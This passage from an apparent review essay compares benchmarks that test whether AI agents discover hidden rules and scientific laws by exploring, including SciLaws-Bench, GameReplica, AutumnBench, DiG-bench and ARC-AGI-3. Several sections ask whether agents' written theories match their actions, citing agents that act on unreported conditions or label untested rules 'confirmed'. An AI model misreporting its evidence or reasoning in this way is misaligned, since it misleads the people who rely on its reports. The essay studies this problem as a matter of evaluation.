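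### New terms in published formulas

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses memorization by starting from recent research instead of textbook laws. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines and two settings. In SciLaws-Real, the agent tries to beat the best published formula using a fixed set of scientific data, without running experiments.

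In SciLaws-Parallel, agents probe a simulator that runs a published formula whose structure the researchers have changed. For example, if the formula describes how earthquake shaking varies with distance, the researchers might add a term for the energy that the ground absorbs. The agent starts with no data and can request up to ten batches of measurements. The number of inputs per batch depends on the size of the original dataset, and the agent can measure each input up to three times to average out noise. It then submits a formula as Python code.

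A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the code with the hidden law and gives one of five scores:

- 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula
- 0.25 for the relevant variables or the general trend
- 0.5 for the published formula
- 0.75 for the published formula plus most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete hidden law

GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.7% and GPT-5.5 at 58.3%. GPT-4o-mini came last of the 14 models with 33.5%. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the tasks, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

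The evidence for this judge is better than for the one in DiscoverPhysics. Five experts independently scored 135 of the same submissions. The judge matched their combined verdict exactly in 66.7% of cases and came within one level in 98.5%. It agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

A more serious problem is that an agent can score 0.5 without learning much from its probes. It has to run at least one experiment, but it could then submit a formula from memory and would score 0.5 if the hidden law was an extension of that formula.

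Huang and colleagues measured how often models could recall a formula without seeing any data. They gave each model a description of the variables and asked it five times for the standard formula, which they counted as recalled if at least three answers had the right form. All 14 models recalled the formula in 11 problems, and none did in 46. In SciLaws-Parallel, the models recovered the published form 92% of the time on those 11 problems and 61% of the time on the 46. They recovered the complete law only 12–13% of the time in both groups.

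The 61% suggests that models can often work out a formula they can't recite. But for a familiar formula, only the two highest scores are good evidence that the agent learned something by exploring. In one task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all 14 models recovered the published formula but none recovered the complete law.

### Rebuilding a game from screenshots

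In the physics benchmarks, the agent knows which quantities matter and looks for the relation between them. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent work out a whole web game and build a working copy. The agent can click, drag, type and reset the game, but it sees only screenshots and can't read the code. It has up to two hours. The benchmark has 125 tasks, from 25 games with five difficulty levels each.

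The agent submits its theory both as a playable web page that copies the game and as a written checklist of rules, such as which moves are legal, how the score changes and what happens when the game ends. Gemini 3.6 Flash grades the submission and GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the grades. The rule score measures how well the checklist matches a reference list. The implementation score is the share of those reference rules that the judges find in the copy's code. The visual score comes from comparing screenshots. The judges assess the game's mechanics by reading the code, not by playing the original and the copy side by side.

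| Model | Rule score | Implementation score | Visual score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

Every model scored higher on implementation than on the written rules. The agents could, like agent D, be acting on conditions they don't report. Partial credit can't explain the gap, because the judges give it only for the written rules, where it should raise the score. But an agent might also leave out a rule because it seems obvious, or combine several rules in one line that the judge only partly accepts.

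The averages can't show which explanation is right or, as in DiscoverPhysics, whether the written theory and the code agree. Since the judges use the same reference list for both scores, they could count the rules that appear only in the code and those that appear only in the checklist. Qiao and colleagues don't report those counts.

Memorization is a problem here too, because the games include Sokoban, Connect Four and the Tower of Hanoi, which are described in any recent model's training data. Agents are instructed not to assume rules from a game's name, and the harder levels add new mechanisms and conditions. Even so, an agent that wrote down the usual rules of Sokoban from memory would get credit for every one that applied.

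The instructions require the agent to label each rule as confirmed, inferred or unknown, and tell it to use "confirmed" only for rules it has verified and can support with a screenshot. The agent also saves its screenshots in order, so a tester could look for the experiment behind each confirmed rule. If an agent marked "a box can't be pushed into a wall" as confirmed but never pushed a box into a wall, its report would misstate its evidence even though the rule was true. The scoring doesn't use these labels.

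Qiao and colleagues studied how the agents explored. The number of actions predicted success poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 made 49 requests to the game server per task on average, while DeepSeek-Flash made 288 and had the lowest score. They also had a language model compare failed runs with successful ones on the same game and level, and found that most failures of the five weaker models began during exploration. Many of these failures had little to do with scientific reasoning, though. In 36 of the 60 DeepSeek-Flash failures they examined, the agent wrote scripts to decode the screenshots pixel by pixel instead of looking at them.

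### Running a theory on the agent's own probes

A score for the final theory doesn't show whether an agent lacked evidence or ignored it. For example, an agent might submit the ordinary inverse-square law, m₁m₂/r², in a NewtonBench-style task where the true force is m₁m₂/r^1.5. Running the submitted theory on the agent's own probes can show whether the agent had evidence against it.

| Probe | m₁ | m₂ | Distance r | Result | Inverse-square prediction |
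|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If the agent made all four probes, it submitted its theory despite a result that contradicted it. If it stopped after the third, its theory fitted everything it had seen, but it had never varied the distance. Agent C made the same mistake when it tried the door only from blue tiles. A test on new inputs would show the same error in both cases. The tester can tell them apart using only the submitted formula and a log of the probes.

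If the agent also wrote down earlier versions of its theory, a tester can run the version from before probe 4 to see what the agent should have expected from that probe. Predicting a result is a harder test than fitting it afterwards, because agents adjust their constants to match data they already have.

If the log contains two rival theories, the tester can also check whether a probe could have distinguished them. The two force laws predict the same result at a distance of 1, so the first three probes can't distinguish them, but the fourth can.

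None of the published scores for NewtonBench, SciLaws-Parallel or GameReplica comes from such a replay. NewtonBench scores the final law. SciLaws-Parallel instructs its judge not to calculate prediction scores. GameReplica agents can compare their copy with the original while they work, but this check doesn't count towards their score. Qiao and colleagues count the screenshots agents take for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 5.5 of its copy and 17.8 of the original. They also identify runs in which an agent wrongly decided that its copy was correct.

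Huang and colleagues analyzed 66 tasks in SciLaws-Real. They re-ran all the code in which an agent had fitted a formula, recorded the fitted constants, and tested each formula on data the agent had not seen. They then compared the best formula each agent had considered with the one it submitted. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, had often found a good law and then submitted a worse one. On a scale from 0 to 1, its best formula was 0.14 better on average than the one it submitted, compared with only 0.03–0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

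This analysis shows what the agents discarded, but it can't show whether their theories guided their experiments, because the agents ran no experiments in that setting. Huang and colleagues left out SciLaws-Parallel because its scores depend on the judge, but a replay there wouldn't need the judge. The tester could run each candidate formula on the next batch of inputs the agent requested and compare the predictions with the measurements returned.

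An agent may fit a formula without believing it. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 often compared more than five formulas in a single step, so none of them counts as the theory the agent held at that point. The tester could still check whether the next inputs were ones for which the formulas predicted different outputs. An agent may also reason about a theory without writing it as code, which leaves the tester nothing to run.

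GameReplica also allows a replay. The server accepts the same kinds of clicks and key presses for the copy as for the original, and the copy has to provide its current state as data. A tester could repeat the agent's exploration in the copy and look for the first action with a different result. If the copy's layout differed slightly, the tester would have to correct for clicks that missed their targets.

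### Matching predictions and matching mechanisms

A program can reproduce results without resembling the process that produces them, most crudely by storing an answer for every input in a table. Huang and colleagues check for this in SciLaws-Real and give no validity marks to formulas that rely on large tables or too many constants. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed the check on 9.3% of tasks and GPT-6 on 0.8%.

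A compact formula can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. In a nuclear-physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of submissions to the same task to see whether the one that predicted better also satisfied more of the scientific requirements. It did so in 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if prediction and validity were unrelated.

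One could reply that a test can only check predictions. No experiment can distinguish two programs that give the same output for every possible input, so it makes little sense to call one true and the other false. Judges of symbolic accuracy already apply part of this argument when they treat algebraically equivalent formulas as the same. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) goes further and scores predictions of the results of new experiments instead of the formula.

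The reply is convincing when the programs agree on every possible input, but a benchmark tests only some of them, and the choice of inputs and error measure can hide a large difference. At a distance of 4, the true force in the example above is twice the inverse-square prediction, yet the difference inside the RMSLE formula is only about 0.06, because adding 1 to two small numbers makes them nearly equal. At a distance of 0.01, the true force is 1,000 and the inverse-square prediction is 10,000, a difference of about 2.3 in the formula. A test with mostly large distances could therefore make the wrong law look nearly right.

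Grading the form of the law can be unfair in the other direction. The judge in SciLaws-Parallel deducts marks for a missing term even if the predictions are close. The variance of the simulator's noise can be up to about a ninth of the signal's, so a small term may be hard to detect with the measurements available. An agent that looked for such a term, found no sign of it and left it out would get the same score as one that never looked.

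A tester could check whether the agent had evidence of a missing term by replaying the submitted formula on the agent's probes and looking for a pattern in the errors. If the errors looked random, the tester would need to calculate whether other measurements within the budget would have revealed the term.

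## Questions and prediction tasks set after exploration

Asking for a formula or a program favours agents that are good at writing them. An agent might learn how a world works well enough to act in it but still be unable to write out the rules, as people often are. In some benchmarks, therefore, the testers let the agent explore and then ask it about particular facts instead of a full theory, or set it tasks that should be hard for anyone who hasn't learned the rules.

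### Exploring without a goal

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no score. It can return to the starting state any number of times, and it decides when to stop. The tester then alters the environment, sets a goal and scores what the agent does. Before exploring, the agent learns what kind of test it will face but not the details. For example, it may know that it will have to notice a change in the rules, but not which rule will change or when.

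AutumnBench has 43 grid worlds with three tests each, for a total of 129 tasks. Most of the grids are 16 cells by 16. The agent sees only the colours of the cells, and it can press an arrow key, click on a cell, wait or reset. Some worlds resemble board games or old arcade games, while others imitate things like growing plants and building sandcastles. Seventeen of the worlds behave partly at random.

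### A treasure hunt and its three tests

Warrier and colleagues print the code for a small treasure hunt to explain how they program these worlds. The arrow keys move a grey probe around a 5×5 grid. A blue bar along the top shows the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one unit. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns its cell gold. The three tests described here are invented but follow AutumnBench's format.

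In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recording of someone else's game. The bar shrinks as the probe approaches a black cell. A mask then covers that part of the grid, and the recording shows a click on the cell. The agent must choose the final contents of the masked area from six options, only one of which shows gold in the right place. It scores 1 for that option and 0 for any other, so random guessing scores one sixth on average.

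In the planning task, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target. If the target is the grey probe in the bottom right corner, an agent that has learned what the arrow keys do can pass even if it never worked out what the bar means.

In change detection, the agent plays a version of the game in which one rule changes partway through, and it has to name the frame in which that happened. Here, the bar might start to grow near treasure instead of shrinking. Warrier and colleagues define the moment of change as the first frame that could not have occurred under the original rules. The definition has to be that strict because of the random error. When the probe is next to a treasure, the old rules can still explain a bar that is one unit too long, but not one that fills the whole row.

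The agent gets full marks for naming the right frame or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier one. For a later frame t, where the true change came at t*, the score is

1.377 ÷ (1 − (t/t*) × e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

If the change came at frame 10, an agent that names frame 20 scores 0.71 and one that names frame 30 scores 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the named frame is.

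### Scores for people and models

Each model had one attempt at each task. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 19.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 20.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 14.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 |

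Claude Opus 4.6, which Warrier and colleagues added in a later revision, averaged 39.9% over the three tests. The human score was 90.2%. In 12 of the 43 worlds, every model scored zero on every test.

However, the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each task, not a typical person's result. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and chose this percentile to represent someone who tried seriously, because many participants seemed to make little effort. On a test scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 if at least five of the 20 attempts succeeded. People probably do have a large lead, but comparing one model attempt with the upper end of 20 human attempts exaggerates it.

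An agent that acted at random reached the planning target 39.9% of the time within 1,000 steps, more often than any model except Claude Opus 4.6. A random agent with that many steps has an advantage over a model that gives up sooner, so the models may still have understood something about the environment. But because random actions succeed so often, reaching the target is weak evidence that an agent has learned the rules.

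Change detection has a similar problem. Random actions trigger the change 80% of the time on average, and a late answer scores at least about 0.2. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then always named the last frame would therefore score at least 0.16. Three of the six models scored below that, and the best reached 0.22.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent is ignorant of the rules, because these tests also require it to work out what follows from them. Warrier and colleagues tested an agent that had access to the program behind each world. It did worse than people on all three tests, partly because its methods were crude. When planning, for example, it searched at most ten steps ahead.

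### Resets, waiting and repeated experiments

AutumnBench doesn't score exploration, but Warrier and colleagues analysed it. In their count of distinct actions, resets and idle steps together made up about 25% of people's actions, split about evenly, compared with 11.5% of o3's and 2.1% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. People's idle steps may partly reflect the interface. The game ran in real time for them, at three to eight frames per second, so pausing to think produced idle steps, while models could choose each step without a time limit.

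How people used resets is better evidence that they were running experiments. To test whether the blue tile matters in the door example, someone can raise the lever, walk to a blue tile and open the door, then reset and do the same from a grey tile. Only the tile changes, so any difference in the result must come from it. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset and measured how much of one sequence reappeared in the other, in the same order. The average overlap was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

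A person could also repeat moves out of habit, without testing anything. To tell the difference, a tester would need to know what the player believed at the time. For the models, written notes provide a record of this.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on one world show how useful it can be to wait without acting. The world begins with one blue cell on a black grid. The model pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left and concluded that the controls were reversed. After more tests, it wrote that the left key moves the cell right and the other three keys move it left. At the edge of the grid the cell stopped following this rule, and the model recorded an "oscillation" and kept pressing keys. Its notes mention no idle step during exploration. In the first frames of the test recording, the cell moved while the player did nothing. It had probably been moving on its own all along, and waiting a few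 steps would have revealed this.

Warrier and colleagues also measured what share of each world's programmed rules came into effect at least once while the agent explored. The share was 92.5% for people, 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet and between 69% and 79% for the other models. Models tended to score higher in worlds where more of the rules had come into effect, but the correlations were modest, from 0.29 to 0.40.

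These figures suggest that missing evidence explains only some of the failures. Claude 4 Sonnet encountered most of the rules in action but still failed most of the tests. An agent can observe a rule operating without learning its conditions, as happened with agent C and the blue tile.

### A quiz made from the game's own facts

Task2Quiz, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests agents' knowledge by asking about it directly. It uses text adventures that store the state of the world as a list of facts, such as in(apple, kitchen). Fixed rules turn this fact into the questions "Where is the apple?" and "Is the apple in the kitchen?" Nobody has to write the questions by hand, and grading needs no LLM judge. Qwen3-32B did better on the quiz than GPT-5.1, although it completed half as many tasks.

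Each question has a condition that specifies what the agent must have done to know the answer, so the answer key depends on what the agent did while exploring. For example, to know whether a chest is locked, the agent must have tried to open it. If it didn't, the correct answer is "non-answerable", and the agent gets no credit for guessing that the chest is locked, even if it is.

Task2Quiz is unusual because an answer has to fit both the world and the agent's history in it. Most benchmarks that grade a statement for truth will accept a lucky guess or a fact the model remembers from elsewhere.

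Liu and colleagues have the agents explore by doing assigned tasks, which together lead through every reachable room and involve every object. A program repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new coverage, giving more weight to objects and interactions than to rooms, until everything is covered. The full benchmark has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the larger ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Liu and colleagues conclude that doing is different from knowing. But the scoring rule may explain some of that steadiness. An agent that fails more tasks sees less of the world, so "non-answerable" becomes the right answer to more questions.

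### Exploration or recall?

GPT-5.1's quiz scores varied with the kind of question.

| Question about | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which room is the apple in? | 62.5% |
| Connections | Can you walk from the kitchen to the hall? | 51.7% |
| Direction | Is the hall east of the kitchen? | 45.7% |
| Keys and locks | Which key opens the chest? | 43.5% |
| Properties | Is the chest locked? | 35.9% |

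Liu and colleagues argue from this pattern that weak exploration limits understanding more than poor recall does. An agent can often learn an object's location from one recent observation, but it has to take extra steps to find out whether a chest is locked. Agents built to finish tasks in few steps have no reason to take them.

The memory experiments give this some support. In the basic set-up, the model can see its whole history during the quiz, so it doesn't have to retrieve anything from storage, but scores were still only 50% to 59%. Adding a memory system lowered GLM-4.6's score, and the best of the three systems improved DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B by less than two points.

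However, the scoring rule weakens the argument from question types. An agent that never tried the chest can get full credit by answering "non-answerable", so a lack of exploration alone doesn't lower its score. The agent loses the point only if it misreports something it had the chance to observe or claims to know something it never checked. Liu and colleagues separated these two cases and found that agents did poorly on questions about properties in both. On questions about directions and connections, many of the correct answers were "non-answerable". The low scores therefore show that agents misjudge what their evidence supports. The share of conditions each agent met, whatever it answered, would measure exploration directly.

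Giving a model a complete record that it did not collect itself separates exploration from recall more cleanly. In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores three connected rooms containing 12 objects. It knows the objects' names but not their locations, and it has up to 20 steps in which to move, turn and look around. It then answers nine kinds of question, such as the direction from one object to another or what it would see from a given spot. The agent reads descriptions such as "front-left and near" in the text version and sees images in the visual version. For comparison, the researchers also gave the same models a record made by a simple program that explores thoroughly.

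| Model | Text, own exploration | Text, program's record | Images, own exploration | Images, program's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 90.4% | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5% | 86.5% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 73.6% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

All three models did better with the program's record. In the text version, it removed about two thirds of GPT-5.2's errors, so most of those errors came from exploration. GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each new door before it had finished looking around the room, and it often stopped exploring too early. It scored 83.9% even with a record that averaged only nine steps.

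In the visual version, seeing the objects correctly and remembering them seem to be bigger problems for the models than deciding where to look, although Zhang and colleagues call active exploration the bottleneck. Even with a good record, GPT-5.2 got 43% of the answers wrong. Three people who tried a few of the visual scenes scored 96.4% while exploring for themselves.

### Maps drawn during exploration

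Zhang and colleagues ask the agent what it believes at every step, rather than only at the end, by having it write down a map with the position and facing direction of each object it has seen. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work presents these maps as a way of looking inside a black box. But a map is a theory report like any other, and the process that answers the questions might not use it.

The researchers compute several scores from what the agent states, each with a different standard of comparison.

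| Measure | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The true layout, at the end of exploration |
| Perception | The true layout of objects that have just come into view |
| Self-tracking | The agent's true position and direction |
| Local–global consistency | A second map, of the current view only, from the same step |
| Stability | The agent's earlier map, to see whether its errors have grown |
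| Uncertainty | The places the agent has and hasn't observed |

None of these compares the map with a particular answer or with the agent's next move. Self-tracking tests whether the agent knows where it is, not whether its moves fit its map. The uncertainty measure comes closest. The agent must pick out the marked points it hasn't yet seen, and the right answer depends on where it has looked. A tester could then check whether the agent moves towards the points it picked.

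Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to answer more questions correctly in scenes where their maps were more accurate. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.47 in the text version and 0.57 to 0.65 in the visual one. It could arise because the models answered from their maps, but also because some scenes were harder, or because a bad view of an object spoiled the map and the answers separately.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the models the true map, scores rose to about 95%, so the models can use a good map when they have one. When the models had to write their own map before answering, scores fell slightly. The researchers infer that a model's internal picture of the rooms is richer than the map it writes. If so, the map leaves out some of what the model uses to answer. The extra writing might also have distracted the models, or committed them to mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

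Comparing an agent's map directly with its answers would need no new data. If the map puts the table due east of the chair, then the agent's answer to "In which direction is the table from the chair?" should be "east". If it answers "north", and north is correct, then its map is wrong and it used something other than the map to answer. This is agent D's pattern, and averages over whole scenes can't reveal it.

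### Beliefs after the world changes

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the agent had finished exploring. They sent it back in to find out what had changed, and then compared its new map with its old one. For objects that had turned, they counted how often the agent still gave the old direction. For objects that had moved, they used a score for what they call belief inertia:

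inertia = cos θ × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle between two arrows that start at the object's true new position. One points to where the agent used to think the object was, and the other to where the agent now thinks it is. The distance between those two believed positions is d, and σ is the agent's typical error on objects that didn't move. If a chair moves from one end of a room to the other and the agent now places it slightly closer to the new spot, the arrows point the same way, d is small and the score is close to 1. If the agent's remaining errors are unrelated to its old belief, the scores average about zero.

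GPT-5.2 kept the old direction for 68.9% of turned objects in the visual version and 5.5% in the text version, compared with 51.1% and 7.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to overwrite old beliefs with new evidence, but the models may not have perceived the new evidence. Both were poor at seeing which way an object faced even on first viewing, with scores of 34% and 44%. In the text version, they could read the direction almost perfectly and rarely kept the old one. Poor perception is a less convincing explanation for the position scores. GPT-5.2's inertia for moved objects was 0.35 with images, well above zero, although it was usually much better at judging position than direction.

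### Testing by choices or by words

Warrier and colleagues argue that a test shouldn't require knowledge to take any particular form. A benchmark that asks for a program, a causal graph or a picture of the next frame can only test systems that produce those things. It can't easily test people, because most can play a grid game but couldn't write its code. Its scores also measure a proxy for understanding, such as the number of wrong pixels or an LLM judge's verdict. They count DiscoveryWorld among such benchmarks. WorldTest scores only actions, so it can test anything that can act. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, also scores only gameplay.

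The main advantage of this approach is that agents get no credit for just reciting a rule. Agent B states the rule but doesn't act on it, so it would do well on a written test but fail this one.

The score doesn't use the agent's reports, so an unfaithful report can't distort it. But the score also doesn't measure whether reports are faithful. Agents A and D would get the same mark because both open the door in the second room, although D would mislead anyone who asked it why the door opened. The models in AutumnBench write down theories as they explore, and a user who read Claude 4 Sonnet's notes about reversed controls would want to know whether the model acted on them.

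An agent's words can also show things that its other answers can't. A single sentence can cover many more situations than a test's designers thought of. One question would reveal what an agent thinks the blue bar means, which the planning example above can't. Words also help to identify mistakes. A wrong choice among six pictures shows that the agent misunderstood something, but the notes on the blue cell show what it misunderstood and which probe would have corrected it. Task2Quiz shows that verbal answers don't need a fallible judge if the questions are narrow enough. *AdaExploreBench* likewise asks agents which factors are relevant.

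Narrow questions can give away part of the answer. Asking agent C whether the colour of the floor matters would suggest a possibility it had never considered. Asking it to state the rule in its own words avoids this problem.

One test could combine the two approaches. In masked-frame prediction, the designers could base each of the five wrong options on a different false theory. In the world with the wandering blue cell, one option could show the cell exactly where it was before the player stopped pressing keys. An agent that believes the keys control the cell should choose that picture. If its notes state this belief but it chooses a different picture, its choice contradicts its report, whichever picture is correct.

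## Games that score play and leave the agent's account ungraded

AutumnBench lets an agent explore and then tests it separately. A game with hidden rules can combine the two steps if nobody can win without finding the rules. The tester then only has to count wins and needs no judge, but what the agent writes about the rules does not affect its score.

### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games designed in this way. The screen is a short string of characters, usually on one line, and each action is a single character. Players are not told the rules or the goal, and they have limited lives and steps per level. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the knaves tell the truth when the knights outnumber them.

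Many of the games include a sandbox called creative mode, where steps don't count towards the level's limit. It usually starts from a different position, so a player can't simply work out a solution there and copy it.

In one of the public games, for example, the player already knows that using an object shown as "n" builds a bridge. On level 3, the barrier is three cells wide and the bridge is too short. The player enters creative mode and discovers that standing on a "~" triples the effect. By then the player can't win the level, so they restart it by using up the remaining steps, then carry the "~" to the barrier and cross on a longer bridge.

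A player who thinks that "~" only lengthens bridges would win this level too, and so would a player who thinks it triples the effect of any object. Only a level with a different object to use on the "~" would show which theory the player holds.

Eight models played all 70 games in a minimal harness. Claude Opus 5 won 50, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Between them, the models won 57 games, but only nine of the 20 hardest. Most of these results come from a single run per game. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, although the players tended to be keen on puzzles and some games took them more than an hour.

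### Giving the agent the rules

A model could lose because it never found the rules, or because it found them and planned badly. To separate these explanations, Battleday and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play again with a short description of each game's rules and winning condition. The description contained no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. (*ExplorationBench*, another test in unfamiliar worlds, also has a condition that supplies the rules.)

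With the rules, Gemini still lost one game, but it completed seven of that game's eight levels, compared with two without the rules. It also almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect if it had been using that mode to look for rules.

This is good evidence that most of the difficulty for Gemini is finding out how the games work. It doesn't show whether the rules or the goal is harder to find out, because the description included both. A player might know what every key does and still not know what the goal of the level is. A third condition that gave the rules but not the goal would help separate the two.

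Game length might also explain part of the effect, though it is unlikely to explain most of it. Battleday and colleagues had the impression that Gemini played worse as its record of past moves grew, and an agent that knows the rules can keep that record shorter by skipping a lot of exploration. But in the game Gemini lost both with and without the rules, its run with the rules was longer (1,558 steps compared with 1,039) and still got much further.

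The control also shows that people can write down the rules of almost all these games briefly enough for a model to use them. A model that wins without help may still be unable to write such a description.

### The debriefs

Besides the minimal harness, Battleday and colleagues tested models in more elaborate ones, such as Claude Code and Codex, on the 20 hardest games. The researchers instructed these agents to write a debrief after the game covering the mechanics they had discovered, the objective, useful strategies and remaining uncertainties. Human players also described how they thought each game worked. The paper reports no scores for the debriefs or the players' descriptions.

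Grading the debriefs would take little extra work, because the correct rules already exist in plain language. The control could also be adapted to grade them without a judge, as in *BoxingGym*. A tester could give Gemini an agent's debrief instead of the true rules and count how many games it wins. If Gemini won fewer games than it does with no help, the debrief would be misleading.

The tester could also compare the section on uncertainties with the agent's actions in creative mode, to see whether the agent ever tried to test the rules it listed as uncertain. A debrief can't show on its own that the agent used the listed rules during play, especially since the agent writes it after learning whether it has won.

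### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also hides both the rules and the goal. Its games take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and it scores how efficiently an agent completes each level:

level score = (actions taken by a person ÷ actions taken by the agent)²

The agent is compared with a middling performer among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A cap stops an unusually short solution from dominating the result, and later levels count for more.

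Under this rule, an agent that repeats an experiment with one thing changed, as people often did in AutumnBench, will score lower than one that guesses correctly the first time. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. DiG-bench, by contrast, doesn't penalize extra steps within the limit, because Battleday and colleagues want to encourage deeper experiments.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features that OpenAI designed. Since the same model got both scores, even a large difference in scores needn't mean that one model is better at discovering rules than another.

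Vision may also affect the scores. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of the public games as short strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. They take this to suggest that part of the original difficulty comes from vision and spatial reasoning. The foundation argues that perception isn't the limiting factor, because a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%.

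Neither result is conclusive, because the harness may have made the grid easier to read, and the rewritten games lost some of their spatial logic. But an agent that misreads the screen could lose even if it is good at working out rules.

The foundation's standard set-up records the model's whole reply and carries it over to the next turn, while the game executes only the final action in it. A tester could therefore compare each stated belief with the move that followed, but the score uses only the moves.

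The foundation has also used a model's written reasoning to infer something about its training data that the model's answer could not have shown. While solving one of the foundation's older puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colours or the name of the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included many such puzzles.

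### Learning over several episodes

Agents in *Learn2Play Bench* play each game several times, so the benchmark can measure improvement as well as success. Ten of its 20 games present the same situation every time. In the other ten, details such as the characters or the menu change while the rules stay the same. In one of these, the promotion game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the agent but working hard does not.

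The table shows results for some of the models run in OpenCode, a harness originally made for programming. Each score is a percentage of the game's reference score, which is either a proven maximum or an estimate. The gain is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few.

| Player | Best episode | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
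| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

The paper emphasizes that the best people outscored every agent. But the human figure takes the best of 21 to 30 participants separately for each game, while each agent's figure is an average of three trials. The average person scored lower than every OpenCode model except GPT-5 Mini.

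A high score doesn't always show that the agent learned something over the episodes. In a game about returning lost property, Claude Opus 5 averaged 90.3 with a method that deletes all memory between episodes. It may have worked out the rules afresh each time, or it may have relied on common sense, such as checking who owns an item before handing it over.

### Full histories and written rules

The memory experiments are more relevant to theory reports. One method gives the agent the complete record of earlier episodes. Others replace the record with the agent's own conclusions. Reflexion adds written lessons after each episode, and EvoTest rewrites a guiding prompt. These lessons and prompts are theory reports that the agent later relies on. The table gives the average score for the best episode in each trial.

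| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Rewritten prompt (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 |

With Kimi K3, the complete history matched or beat both summarising methods on all of the paper's main measures. The paper's explanation is that an agent can return to the original evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong, whereas a summary may preserve only the conclusion. This is plausible, but the lead is smaller than the usual variation between trials, and with Claude Opus 5 both summarising methods did better than the complete history. So complete histories can help more than written rules, but not reliably.

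Written rules can mislead an agent, as happened in the game GemForge. Players combine ingredients into gems, and gems into more valuable gems. One agent, Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, had tried only one fusion, of jade and opal, and got slag. By the fifth episode its prompt prohibited all tier-2 and tier-3 fusions, including at least one that would have worked.

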